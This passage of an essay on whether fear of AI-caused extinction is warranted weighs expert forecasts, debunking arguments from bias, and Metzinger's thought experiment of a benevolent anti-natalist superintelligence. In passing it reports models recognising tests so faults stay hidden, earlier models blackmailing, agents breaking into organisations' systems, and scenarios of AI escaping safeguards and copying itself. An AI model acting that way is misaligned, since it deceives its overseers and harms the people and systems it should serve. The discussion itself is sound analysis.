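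Grossi shows how much the gap could matter. One unknown route to avoiding disaster with a 50% chance of success would halve the 6.25% to about 3.1%, and four such routes would reduce it to 0.39%. Since nobody can say how many there are, Grossi concludes that we probably cannot give the chance of disaster a definite number or even a range. This is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but it is only a weak reason for calm, because even four such routes would leave a chance of about one in 256.

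### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The most quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* presents critics' view of the survey. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that it asked about similar outcomes in four ways, and that the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. The result therefore does not depend on the wording of a single question, though all four medians could still be wrong.

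Newer figures come from LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, panel members estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed over a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports their estimates for two scenarios. If AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert puts the chance at 2%. If AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, the figure is 10%, compared with 15% for a catastrophe of that size from any cause.

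The same institute held a forecasting tournament in 2022 that included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about many subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked together on the question. The table compares the survey medians with the two groups' forecasts in that project.

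| Who answered | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, with no date | 5% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100, after slow progress | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | The same, after rapid progress | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
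| Worried group in the joint project | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group in the joint project | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 0.12% |

Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same question as the 2023 survey to an audience at Harvard University, whose median answer before the event was about 50%. People who attend an event about extinction are probably more worried than most. Prominent individuals' estimates also vary widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at 10% to 25%. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google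 DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows AI.

The word "catastrophe" can also mislead, because it may include losses that humanity could survive many times over. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, but a financial loss of 100 billion dollars was enough to count as catastrophic.

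Kauk also asked 241 language models the 2023 question. Their answers varied far less than the researchers' had, with a median of 10% and 90% of them between 3.5% and 15.8%. This is hardly independent evidence, because the models were probably trained on human writing that included the published surveys.

### Whether such numbers can guide anyone

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives reasons to doubt expert forecasts. When the 2023 survey asked about the automation of all labour instead of machines able to do most human jobs, the median date moved by more than 69 years. Experts also have no track record of predicting this kind of technology. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. AI needed about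 a year to solve one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis.

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress before. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts in the 2022 tournament gave probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that language models later reached on three tests, while superforecasters gave 9%, 7% and 20%. The superforecasters, who also thought extinction less likely, were therefore more surprised by AI's progress. This weakens their extinction forecast only to the extent that it relied on slow progress. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also found the two groups about equally accurate over all 38 questions settled by mid-2025.

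Experiments on misbehaving models also can't establish the probability of extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that such research can establish particular ways a system can fail, but that someone must still explain how a failure would become permanent and worldwide.

These are strong objections to precise estimates, such as a claim that the chance is 5% rather than 2% or 10%. They don't justify avoiding estimates altogether, because a government that does nothing about the danger is acting as though the chance were close to zero, and that estimate needs support too. The surveys do show that few people who have studied the question think either that the danger is negligible or that disaster is likely.

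### Agar's reasons not to worry

Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, grants that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, but thinks it rational to expect a solution. He contrasts building a battery that would drive a car 600 kilometres with fetching a live Tyrannosaurus from the Cretaceous, neither of which anyone could do at the time. The best electric car managed 435 kilometres, but engineers could expect to reach 600 by continuing the work they were already doing, and they have since done so. Nobody had any idea how to start fetching the Tyrannosaurus. Agar thinks controlling AI is like improving batteries, because progress in AI will supply the solution, and delaying that progress would delay the solution too.

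Agar also accuses Bostrom of confusing the claim that progress in AI will probably produce a superintelligence with the goal of exterminating humanity with the claim that people could do little to stop a superintelligence if it formed that goal. Agar is right that Bostrom's stories of an AI outwitting its guards support only the second claim, which could be true even if no AI ever formed the goal. But fear can be warranted even if the goal is improbable. If there were a 5% chance that a superintelligence would form it, and a 90% chance that people would then fail to stop it, the chance of disaster would be 4.5%.

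Agar thinks the goal is very improbable because he expects the first artificial agents to be clumsy. His example is IBM's Watson, which could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a trip there. If machines' ability to act develops gradually, early ones will misbehave noticeably. If a system that studied the causes of cancer decided to give people the disease, people would soon notice it recommending tobacco and sunbeds. Programmers could then correct it, much as parents correct a child.

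Ten years later, Agar's argument looks partly right. AI agents did go through a stage of obvious blunders, and developers have trained some of these faults away. But Agar imagined programmers rewriting the faulty code, whereas a language model's behaviour comes from billions of parameters that nobody wrote. An agent that can break into real organisations' computers is also no longer clumsy in the way Watson was. And models now recognise many tests, so a fault could disappear from the test results while remaining in the model.

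The battery comparison is also weak because battery engineers are trying to increase range, whereas most progress in AI increases what the systems can do. That progress makes them safer only if methods of control keep up. Cappelen and colleagues expect these methods to fall behind from time to time, leaving a dangerous period whenever a new ability arrives before its safeguards.

### One try or many

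Agar expected developers to get plenty of "do overs", or chances to correct an AI and try again. Barnett and colleagues agree, but Yudkowsky and Soares hold that developers will get no second attempt with the first system able to defeat humanity. All of them accept that developers can practise on weaker systems, but they disagree about how far the lessons will apply to stronger ones.

Developing AI gradually, over many generations, does not by itself make catastrophe unlikely. Suppose each new generation brings a 1% risk of catastrophe. Over 50 generations, the total risk is about 40%. If people learned enough from each generation to halve the risk of the next, the total would stay under 2%, however many generations followed. Optimists therefore need to show both that development is gradual and that the risk falls quickly.

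Learning also depends on failures people can see and survive. The median LEAP expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage, and some forecasters expect such warnings to bring protective rules before anything worse happens. Cappelen and colleagues describe how the warning might never come. In their scenario, a safety measure stops an AI from destroying a small city, so nobody intervenes in further research, and a few years later a stronger system gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. They suggest being ready to use an accident to win support for a ban, though they do not want anyone to cause one.

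Grossi points out that an attempted ban could backfire. Accidents at nuclear plants caused research funding to dry up, which arguably left the world relying on older, less safe reactors. If funding for AI research dried up too and someone built a powerful system anyway, the people trying to oversee it might have only outdated methods.

### How small a chance can deserve fear

Price (2023) states in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it, a rule he finds everywhere from aviation to zoo-keeping. One way to apply the rule is to calculate the expected loss. With about eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 400 million lives. The sceptical group's forecast for existential catastrophe was 0.12%, or about one in 800. No regulator would approve an airliner with that chance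 of crashing on each flight, and if the catastrophe were extinction, the expected loss would be nearly ten million lives.

But expected loss alone would justify almost any fear. Suppose a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magic to kill a trillion people if you refuse. If you give this a one in a billion chance of being true, refusing carries an expected loss of 1,000 lives, so you should apparently hand it over. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. A sensible standard has to let people disregard harms that are virtually impossible, as Blatter's account of danger does. Some arguments about AI resemble the mugger's, such as the claim that any reduction in risk, however tiny, outweighs everything else because trillions of people might live in the future. But the ordinary case for concern doesn't rely on such tiny probabilities, since one chance in 800 is within the range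 of risks that people insure against.

Agar replies that we accept small risks of death all the time. A morning jog briefly raises the chance of a fatal heart attack, but the benefits of exercise make it worthwhile, and AI might likewise bring benefits such as helping to treat cancer or reduce poverty. This is a fair reply to anyone who would forbid all risk. But a jogger knows roughly how small the danger is and risks only her own life, whereas a few companies would be taking the risk of AI for everybody, and estimates of that risk differ more than a hundredfold.

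Delaying AI would also mean losing lives that it could have saved. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, LEAP's forecasters associate rapid progress with over a million fewer deaths from diseases that people cannot yet eradicate, and with ten more years of life expectancy. Suppose that delaying AI by a year would lead to a million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points. If AI could have prevented all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, the delay would need to lower that chance by 0.75 points.

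A delay that gives researchers time to solve the problem could easily meet those requirements. A delay that only lets a less careful developer finish first could not, because it would lead to deaths without making anyone safer. People who agree that the chance of disaster is 5% can therefore still disagree about slowing down. But proportionate fear at 5%, or even at 1%, would mean supporting expensive precautions, though it need not involve constant worry.

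### What each side would do

The people most worried about superintelligence want to stop its development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that avoiding extinction requires every relevant company and government to join in halting the race to build it. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, two critics of Cappelen and colleagues, suggest that anger over lost jobs could build support for a ban. Cappelen and colleagues reply that this is doubtful, because the Luddites failed to keep machines out of England's textile industry and discontented workers in one country have little influence on research in another. They did find one encouraging precedent in New Jersey, where an old law inspired by fear of automation still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol.

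Agar thinks research should continue, with reasonable steps to reduce the risk but without the alarmist rhetoric. He is glad that a few people worry about superintelligence, just as he is glad that a few worry about an invasion from space. Cappelen and colleagues think the best precautions depend on which route to survival looks most promising. People who trust in oversight should fund tools that detect and disable misaligned systems, while those who trust in alignment have a reason to treat AI systems well, perhaps even to give them rights, so that the systems have less cause for conflict with people.

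The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that any policy of caution faces a problem if the danger builds up slowly, because no single new model adds enough risk to justify refusing it. A long series of reasonable approvals could still end in disaster. One remedy is to agree on limits in advance. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies do this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would restrict how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

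They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in five would have a perplexity of 5, and better models have lower scores. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. If so, a limit meant to keep AI under control would encourage the kind of training that depends least on human writing and is therefore perhaps most likely to produce alien goals.

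## Whether bias explains the fear or the lack of it

People who disagree about a danger often explain each other's views instead of answering them. Critics of the fear of AI attribute it to films, prejudice or a dislike of change, while people who hold the fear attribute their critics' calm to wishful thinking. Both may be right about the other side's psychology, but that is weaker evidence about AI than they tend to assume.

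### What a debunking argument can do

A debunking argument claims that a belief or feeling is unsupported because its cause has nothing to do with its truth. Suppose a woman is convinced that her neighbour is a thief, then learns that a hypnotist planted the conviction. The hypnotist would have planted it whether or not the neighbour steals, so she should stop relying on it, but she shouldn't conclude that he is honest. If she also has a video of him stealing her silver, she still has good reason to believe he is a thief.

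Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. A feeling is evidence of danger only if people are more likely to have it when the danger is real. Suppose 80% of people would fear intelligent machines whether or not the machines were dangerous. Someone who puts the chance of danger at 5% should then keep it at 5% after learning that 80% of people are afraid, rather than lower it to zero. A debunking argument can therefore show that a fear is unwarranted, but it cannot show that the fear does not fit.

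To show that the fear is unjustified, a critic must establish that the suspected bias caused it, that the bias would have caused it even if there were no danger, and that nothing else supports it. The third requires examining the arguments about AI directly.

### Whether people project human ambition onto machines

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), the psychologist Steven Pinker writes that visions of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argues that despots and psychopathic killers exist because natural selection shaped the brains of one species of primate, not because intelligence makes anyone want to rule. He finds it telling that many people who predict disaster never imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate.

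Pinker is right that being intelligent is different from wanting something. This point is close to the orthogonality thesis, on which the fear relies, and it equally implies that a superintelligence need not care about people. The usual argument for the fear then appeals to instrumental convergence, which doesn't require a machine to want to dominate anyone. That argument has serious weaknesses, but it doesn't project male ambition onto machines.

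In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker discusses this version of the fear separately, using examples such as an AI that floods a town because someone told it to maintain the water level behind a dam. He calls such scenarios self-refuting because they assume that humans gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and that an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains would be stupid enough to misunderstand a simple request.

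The point about testing is a fair objection to stories in which one untested machine suddenly runs the world. It is weaker if people hand over control gradually, to systems that may recognise the tests. The point about stupidity conflicts with Pinker's own distinction between intelligence and goals. An AI could understand that nobody wants the town flooded and flood it anyway, because keeping the town dry was not one of its goals.

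Language models also weaken the diagnosis of bias. Pinker contrasts minds that evolution shaped with machines that engineers design, but a language model learns from what evolved minds have written, including a great deal about conquest and revenge. That training is a reason to expect some human ambition in such a system, and also some human kindness.

### Whether the fear is a prejudice against outsiders

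In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, the economist Robin Hanson makes a more moral accusation, that people are "othering" AI as they have often othered groups they feared, marking them out for suspicion, exclusion or domination. He blames prejudice against metal minds and a fear of change, made worse by ignorance of what future AIs will be like. An earlier essay in Quillette (2017) links the fear to an evolved wariness of rival groups, since our ancestors found the tracks of 20 strangers scarier than the tracks of one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The real reason we're afraid of robots* (2020), a thinking machine unsettles our belief that minds are not physical, and we mistake our own unease for a threat from the machine. All these explanations fit the same feeling, so we cannot tell from the feeling which of them is correct.

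The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's argument like this:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless.
2. In fact, AIs are not more likely to do or have any of these things.
3. The extra fear is therefore an arbitrary partiality towards our own group.

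Carlsmith points out that some differences deserve fear. If Bob likes murdering people, it is reasonable, not intolerant, to worry about Bob gaining power. Carlsmith grants that people have often mistaken harmless differences for murderous ones, but calling the fear of AI "othering" does not establish which kind of difference AI presents. Hanson first has to show that AIs would be no more dangerous than future humans. If he could show that, the fear would lose its main support without any appeal to prejudice, which would only explain why people had made the mistake.

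Hanson gives reasons to expect this. He thinks companies will design AIs to think and act roughly like humans, to fit roles made for humans, and that law will restrain them as it restrains us. Working adults could try to kill all the retirees and take their property, but they don't. Hanson says economists attribute this mainly to the threat of punishment and social disapproval rather than kindness. People who started such a revolution would also have to fear becoming victims of the next one.

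Carlsmith thinks this needs more argument. An AI could do a human job without having human values, and laws might stop protecting people if AIs held most of the hard power. Workers also have a reason to protect retirees, since most of them expect to grow old, but AIs would lack that reason to protect humans because they don't expect to become human.

Hanson's other reason is that future humans will be stranger than we suppose. He argues that human values have changed dramatically since ancient times, mostly through competition, chance and economic change rather than reflection, and he expects this to continue even without AI. Our descendants might then have alien goals too, and it would be inconsistent to fear AIs for this but not our descendants.

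Carlsmith observes that someone could remove the inconsistency by worrying more about human descendants instead of less about AI. Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values, but beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be equally glad that nobody had prevented them from existing. Carlsmith thinks it is better to ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad on reflection. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson cannot be reassured by this, because he denies that reflection had much to do with the change. Carlsmith still shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling what later generations value.

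The comparison with descendants also leaves out violence. Human values could drift for ten generations without anyone killing their parents, but many people fear that AI would kill people alive today.

The accusation of othering is stronger against the habit of treating all AIs as one side. Bostrom said that tall people have no common cause against everyone else, and a commenter on Carlsmith's essay says the same of clever people. An AI that developers had trained to catch deception would have no obvious reason to join AIs that deceive. Another commenter replies that this assumes many of the AIs are reliably aligned. If they were not, the result for humans could be much the same as if the AIs had united.

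### Whether people merely prefer things as they are

Status quo bias is an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect that it causes much of the opposition to enhancing human intelligence. Their evidence includes a survey that asked electricity customers in California to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Some customers already had much more reliable service than others. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it, and 5.8% chose the reliable service.

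Bostrom and Ord's reversal test applies to people who think that raising intelligence would have bad consequences overall. Most of them would also deny that lowering it would be better, which commits them to thinking that human intelligence is now at a local optimum, a level from which a small change in either direction makes things worse. A walker set down at a random point on a hilly path is unlikely to be on a summit, because one direction leads uphill from almost everywhere. Anyone who claims that the walker is on a summit needs a reason. If opponents of enhancement cannot give a reason for thinking that human intelligence is at an optimum, Bostrom and Ord think we should suspect status quo bias.

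Bostrom and Ord consider four possible reasons against raising human intelligence. Evolution may already have produced the best level of intelligence, but it selected for reproduction in conditions very different from ours, not for happiness. The transition might be too burdensome, though people would bear that burden only once and would keep the benefits. The risks might be too great, but a tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of humans, could not have foreseen music or poetry when deciding whether to become as intelligent as we are. Some philosophers also think we have no duty to create people merely because their lives would be better. Bostrom and Ord reply that almost everyone sees something wrong with deliberately choosing less intelligent children, and that the same reasons may favour choosing more intelligent ones.

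The "double reversal test" is harder to reject. In the test, a poison enters the water supply and will give everyone mild brain damage, but a permanent gene therapy can offset it exactly. Surely people should take the therapy. Many years later the poison starts to disappear, and everyone will become more intelligent than before unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. But the result is the same as if people had enhanced themselves without any poison, so it is hard to see why enhancing themselves would have been bad.

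Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, says that Bostrom and Ord need to modify their description of the reversal test and clarify the burden of proof it imposes. He adds that they miss one way of meeting this burden, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they think. Nebel, in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, goes further and argues that a bias towards the status quo is not always irrational, since it can be reasonable to favour valuable things that already exist. Few people would call it a mistake for a family to keep a grandmother's table instead of exchanging it for a slightly better one. Some attachment to humanity as it is might be reasonable in the same way.

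The test is also weaker against the fear of posthumans than against opposition to modest enhancement. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a note that it gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, since a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a peak. They suggest extending the test by imagining a series of poisonings, each followed by therapy and recovery, until average intelligence is far above today's level. They then ask at which point people should have refused. This is a good question, but everyone in the story improves together, while many people fear that a few will leave the rest behind.

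Bostrom and Ord say the test can cover choices about what new kinds of people to create. It is difficult to apply to superintelligent AI. There are no superintelligences now, so nobody can ask whether having fewer would be better, and it would be no great coincidence if the best number were zero. We could instead ask whether the world would be better if AI were less capable than it is today. Some people who fear AI would say yes, which passes the test. Others might say that today's AI is useful and still too weak to take over, which is at least a reason for preferring something near the present level. The test is even less applicable to alien goals, because people who fear minds with such goals would welcome a change from the status quo to AI systems with goals closer to ours.

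### Whether the fear is an old story retold

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) finds that warnings about AI follow the same six stages as religious prophecies of the end of the world: a flawed world, a prophecy, a period of trials, near destruction, intervention by a higher power, and a utopia. In the AI version, the researcher who solves the alignment problem takes the place of the higher power. Thelot cites a list of more than 200 predicted apocalypses and infers that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as expressions of "repressed ancient anxieties".

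The resemblance is real, but a warning about nuclear war can follow much the same pattern: something is wrong, disaster is coming, and people will live in peace if they act in time. Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism was more useful, because it concerned how people defend a belief rather than the story they tell. The failed predictions deserve more attention because they show that people become convinced of approaching doom very easily, so a feeling of conviction should count for little. They do not show that every such warning is false, and only a civilisation that had survived could compile a list of failed predictions.

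Science fiction could influence the fear more directly. Davies and Roy-Stang (2025) discuss the availability heuristic, the habit of relying on the information that comes to mind most easily. Someone who has just watched a film in which killer robots destroy the world may think AI more dangerous, while a cheerful film about AI could have the opposite effect. They also suggest that films such as *The Terminator* can act as anchors, starting points from which people adjust their judgements too little. These are mostly predictions from general psychology, and Davies and Roy-Stang propose experiments to test whether they hold for AI.

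Opinions about AI can move quickly. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 89 people estimated the risk before and after a public lecture event, and their median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. They may have heard good arguments or been caught up in the mood of the room, and the change in their answers is consistent with either.

Stories may also create some of the danger they describe. If Anthropic is right that stories about malicious machines led its earlier models to blackmail, those stories would be a poor basis for debunking the fear, because a debunking argument has to trace a belief to a cause unconnected with its truth.

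### Whether calm is the real bias

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, uses the psychology of error to explain a lack of fear. He suggests that if anyone destroys the Earth, it will probably be by mistake, so common reasoning errors are worth studying. One source of error is the availability heuristic, by which people judge how likely an event is by how easily they recall examples, since nobody can remember human extinction. Yudkowsky also thinks that extinction triggers a "different mode of thinking", in which people who would never hurt a child hear about a threat to everyone and reply that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive.

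Experiments give some support to the view that bias explains the lack of fear. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) studied 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants thought humanity should prevent its own extinction, but they did not see extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that humanity barely survived and could recover from. More of them saw extinction as uniquely bad when the question was about a non-human species.

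In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people how likely human extinction from any cause was within about a century. They also asked how likely it would have to be before preventing it should be society's highest priority.

| Participants | Median estimate of the chance of extinction | Median chance needed for top priority |
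|---|---|---|
| 185 people in the United States | 5% | 30% |
| 143 people in China | 15% | 40% |

Coleman and colleagues then tried to make the scale of extinction vivid by asking some of a further 1,000 Americans to think first about a risk to a city of one million people. This lowered the median chance of extinction that participants required before giving its prevention top priority, from 20% to 9.5%, but did not raise the priority they gave it over healthcare, education and other causes. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value did not change priorities either, though it lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

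These people were not complacent about the probability, since the American median of 5% is close to the 6% that Coleman and colleagues cite from a survey of 80 experts on extinction risk. If they made a mistake, it was letting their estimates affect their priorities so little. Even that may not be a mistake, because someone might reasonably doubt that spending more would reduce the risk much, or feel a stronger duty to people who are suffering now. The wording also matters, because 62.7% of the Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority when the question mentioned no competing causes.

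Optimism is another possible cause of calm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring the most advanced AI, draws on research into why people often fail to insure against rare disasters. Short-sighted people underestimate the chance of a loss, and overconfident people overrate their own skill, knowledge or prospects. A long run of success can encourage both faults. Davies and Roy-Stang warn that a series of excellent results from AI could look like a stable trend until a disaster happened.

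Pinker's 2015 essay shows how easily people assume that tomorrow will resemble today. Pinker called progress in AI "hype-defyingly slow" and wrote that human-level AI was still 15 to 25 years away, "just as it always has been". He argued that this slow pace would give engineers plenty of time to add safeguards. Ten years later, AI systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The pace of progress no longer supports his conclusion, though his argument about where the desire for power comes from is unaffected.

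Ignorance may also explain some of the lack of fear. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about AI safety might make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to study it.

Some errors can make people either too afraid or not afraid enough. In an experiment that Davies and Roy-Stang describe, participants could bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven independent attempts from a bag that was 10% red, or on drawing red all seven times from a bag that was 90% red. They consistently chose the second bet, although it had a 48% chance of winning and the first had a 52% chance. People tend to overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of many events will.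 They may therefore overestimate how likely a detailed story is, such as one in which an AI escapes, copies itself and builds a weapon. But they may also underestimate the chance that humans lose control in one of many other ways.

### Who gains from fear and from calm

Both sides also have financial interests. AI companies sell more if customers feel safe, and Davies and Roy-Stang note that people may come to believe a product is safe because its maker keeps advertising that it is. Barnett and his co-authors, who deny that training produces alien goals, founded an AI company. Many safety researchers, meanwhile, need funding from people who take the danger seriously, and Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell. AI companies can also profit from fear. A company that warns that its next model may be dangerously powerful is also advertising the model, and strict rules might hurt its smaller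 competitors more than they hurt the company.

Such interests are a good reason to check what people say, especially when we have to take their word for it, as with a company's unpublished safety test. They matter much less when anyone can examine the argument. Admissions that could cost the speaker money deserve some extra trust. Anthropic's report that its models had broken into real organisations' systems is an example, although a reputation for candour also benefits the company.

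Hanson thinks companies' self-interest should make us calmer. Companies test and monitor their AIs because they are liable for the damage, and an AI that misbehaves mostly harms its makers and their customers. This is persuasive for ordinary failures. But a company cannot lose more than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to avoid killing a billion people than a million, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue.

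### Whether the biases cancel out

Nobody has measured how strongly the biases towards fear and towards calm each affect beliefs about AI, and it would be a coincidence if they were equal and cancelled out. They may also affect different things. A frightening film might raise someone's estimate of the probability of disaster, while neglect of scale weakens their response to it. That person would think a catastrophe more likely than the evidence suggests and still do too little about it.

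If debunking arguments succeed against both the fear and the lack of it, the chance of disaster is whatever the other evidence supports, which need not be 50%. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) suggests that public disputes are mostly about that evidence. The study used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. Guests on opposing sides disagreed mainly about what would happen and what would cause it, and much less about values or present facts.

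The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, LeCun thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is effectively zero, while Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures as they have for earlier technologies, such as personal AI assistants that block manipulative AIs the way filters block spam. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because extremely complex software would have to run for a century or more without a single error, and one failure could be final.

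Koçak and colleagues analysed what the guests said, not why they believed it, so bias may still have influenced which claims each man found plausible. But finding a bias in either man would not show whether people could recover from losing control of an AI.

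## Whether people fear a mind that would expose their own biases

A mind's goals might look alien because it lacks a prejudice that nearly every human has. Goals that people would endorse on reflection are not truly alien, so some of the fear may be of having their biases exposed, much as a manager might fear an honest auditor. The hardest case is a mind that is kind, understands what people value, and concludes that there should be no more people.

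### A kind machine that wants humanity to end

Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligence that is better than humans at moral reasoning as well as science, and whose makers accept this. Alignment has succeeded: the machine respects people's interests and the values they gave it, and helps them in many ways. It then reasons as follows:

1. People place a very high value on the happiness of all sentient beings, and the machine respects this value.
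2. It studies living creatures and finds that they suffer far more than they notice. Almost none of them achieves even a neutral balance of good and bad experience.
3. Suffering is more than the reverse of happiness, because it brings urgency and a loss of control. Most people already feel that helping someone in pain is more urgent than making a happy person happier. The machine infers that, without realising it, people value reducing suffering above increasing happiness.
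4. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
5. It would therefore be best for future self-conscious beings never to exist.
6. Humans cannot see this because of "existence bias", a drive to go on existing that evolution built into them.

The machine then decides to act benevolently, and the story ends there. The German philosopher Metzinger has in mind anti-natalism, the view that coming into existence is bad. Anti-natalists generally want people to stop having children, not to kill anyone, so humanity would end peacefully.

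Metzinger offers the scenario as a tool for thinking, to show that a purely ethical machine could conceivably reach this conclusion without any fault in its goals. He says it is "not a prediction" and gives it no probability. He does claim that existence bias is real, and calls it our deepest cognitive bias. He thinks people will do almost anything to prolong their existence, and when in doubt choose survival even if that is irrational. A superintelligence without the bias could calmly end its own existence if it saw good reason to. He expects humans to immediately declare war on such a machine.

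### What the machine has to assume

The argument depends on the empirical premise that lives contain more suffering than the people living them realise. Metzinger admits that this premise might be false, and that people might be able to make it false through meditation, new drugs or brain technology. In his "Scenario 2", the superintelligence helps them do so, and human lives become clearly worth living. Wild animals would still suffer, though, and perhaps no one could help them.

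Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, lists some of the evidence for pessimism, including 280 million people with depression and 735 million who are malnourished. These figures are appalling, but they cannot show that suffering outweighs joy, because they don't measure joy. Many people would say they are glad to be alive, though Metzinger can answer that existence bias would make them say so anyway.

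That answer is a debunking argument, so at most it removes a reason to think that life is good, without giving any reason to think that life is bad. Only Metzinger's machine has an independent measure of the balance. Evolution might also have biased people in the other direction, since an animal that paid more attention to injuries than to pleasures would have been quicker to avoid danger.

The moral premise is about how much suffering counts relative to joy. Suppose a life contains 60 units of joy and 40 of suffering. If both count equally, the life is 20 units ahead, but if suffering counts double, it is 20 behind. If only suffering counts, a single toothache makes an otherwise delightful life worse than no life at all. A machine that knew every fact about human lives would still have to choose between these weights. The common feeling that pain is more urgent does not settle the choice,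 because someone can think that relieving pain should come before providing pleasure without preferring a world that has neither.

The claim that non-existence could be in someone's best interests is also doubtful, because people who never exist have no interests. Metzinger could say instead that having a child creates suffering that nobody had to undergo. But it usually creates joy too, so the answer again depends on how much weight we give to each.

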